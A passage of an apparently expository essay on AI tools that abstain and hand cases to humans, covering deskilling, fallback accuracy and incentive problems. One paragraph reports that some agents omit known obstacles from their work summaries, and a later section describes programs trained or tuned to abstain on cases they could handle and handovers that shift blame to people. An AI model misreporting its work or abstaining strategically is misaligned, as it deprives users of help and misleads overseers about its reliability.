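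If the effect is real, a buyer estimating the value of a fallback should measure people's accuracy with the tool in place. In the earlier example, a person got 80% of a program's missing cases right, which brought its total to 93.5%, just ahead of a rival's 93%. If that person scored 80% when working alone but 73% after an abstention, the total would be 92.8%, just below the rival's.

Experience with decision-support software may reduce the effect. Among the 78 clinicians who had used such software before, missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points when the model deferred, compared with 13 points among the other 181. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so Jabbour and colleagues could not tell whether the experience made the difference.

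When AI agents work for hours unsupervised, the problem may be in what they report. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. An agent that leaves a known obstacle out of its summary satisfies the second premise but violates the third, and the summary gives its user no sign of the obstacle.

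### People who rarely decide

A fallback can fail because too many cases reach it at once, or because too few do. If a program handles 95% of the 2,000 scans a radiologist used to read in a year, the radiologist is left with 100, or about two a week. All of these are scans that were difficult for the program, and the radiologist has lost the routine work that kept them in practice.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found signs that doctors become less skilled at working without AI after they start using it. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths during bowel examinations. The study compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least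 one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (of 795) to 22.4% (of 648).

The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. The AI assistant was also sometimes switched off, rather than abstaining. But the study did measure how well people perform without a tool they are used to, which the fourth premise depends on.

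A hospital can keep its staff in practice by sending them some cases that the program could have handled. If the radiologist also read a random 10% of the 1,900 scans the program answers, and saw its answer only afterwards, the radiologist's yearly total would rise from 100 scans to 290. This would use some of the time the program was meant to save, but the hospital could continuously check both the program's answers and the radiologist's, and notice if either got worse.

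### Absent when most needed

A critic could grant all four premises and still say that such a tool isn't worth trusting, because it answers easy cases that anyone could have answered and gives no answer when the user really needs help.

The Serengeti photographs partly support this objection. Individual volunteers were right about 96% of the time over the whole collection, but Bondi and colleagues' participants were right only about 60% of the time on the deferred photographs. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the participants were different people and the researchers had picked photographs that the AI often got wrong. Still, people and the AI tended to fail on the same images, which makes people a weak fallback when the AI defers.

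The best argument for trusting a tool that sometimes cannot answer is that it handles the easy cases, which frees time for the hard ones. Bondi and colleagues estimated that their system, which deferred on 1% of photographs, would leave conservation staff with about three hours of work a month instead of 302. The staff could then show each difficult photograph to five people and still save most of their time.

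The reply works only if the doctor spends the saved time on the hard cases. A doctor with 900 easy patients and 100 hard ones might be right about 99% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 951 patients in all. If a program takes over the easy patients with the same 99% accuracy, the total stays at 951. If the doctor uses the extra time to reach 70% on the hard patients, the total rises to 961. If the hospital instead cuts the doctor's hours, and lack of practice lowers accuracy on the hard patients from 60% to 50%, the total falls to 941. The program behaves identically in all three cases, so a buyer can't learn whether the total will rise or fall by testing the program alone.

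The critic also needs to say what the tool should do instead of abstaining. If it guessed on the hard cases, it would give an answer, but that answer might not help. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians were right 50% of the time when they saw misleading scores and 55% when the program hid them. As with the postcode clerk, a guess is useful only where it is better than the fallback's answer, which it will be in some hard cases.

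### Abstaining to protect a score or shift blame

The objection is harder to answer if the tool abstains for the wrong reasons. When a hospital publishes its surgeons' death rates, the surgeons have an incentive to turn away the sickest patients, because this improves their figures. A software company that advertises its program's accuracy "on cases answered" has the same kind of incentive to set the confidence threshold for answering too high. Developers can also cause the problem unintentionally. If they train a model with a large penalty for errors and none for abstaining, it will learn to abstain on cases it could have handled.

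A buyer can look for such *strategic abstention* by checking the withheld predictions. Suppose the specification tells a program to answer whenever it is at least 90% likely to be right. If 97% of its withheld predictions are correct, it is holding back answers it should have given. A lower average would not rule out strategic abstention, because 50 predictions that were nearly all right could be mixed with 50 that were mostly wrong. The buyer should therefore check each band of confidence separately. This test needs access to the withheld predictions, which the company may not provide.

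Abstention can also shift blame from the program to the person who takes over. If a program hands over a case and the doctor then makes a mistake, the record shows a doctor's mistake and a program that worked as designed. But the handover may have come too late for anyone to do better, or left the doctor with no useful information. An extreme case is a driver-assistance system that returns control to the driver a second before a crash. American safety regulators have addressed this since 2021 by requiring companies to report certain crashes if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

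Hospitals could adopt a similar rule and count every wrong decision that follows an abstention as an error by both the program and the doctor. This would sometimes overstate the program's faults, because some cases are too hard for any program or doctor. But the program could no longer improve its record by handing over a case at the last moment, and hospitals would see how often the handover itself does harm.
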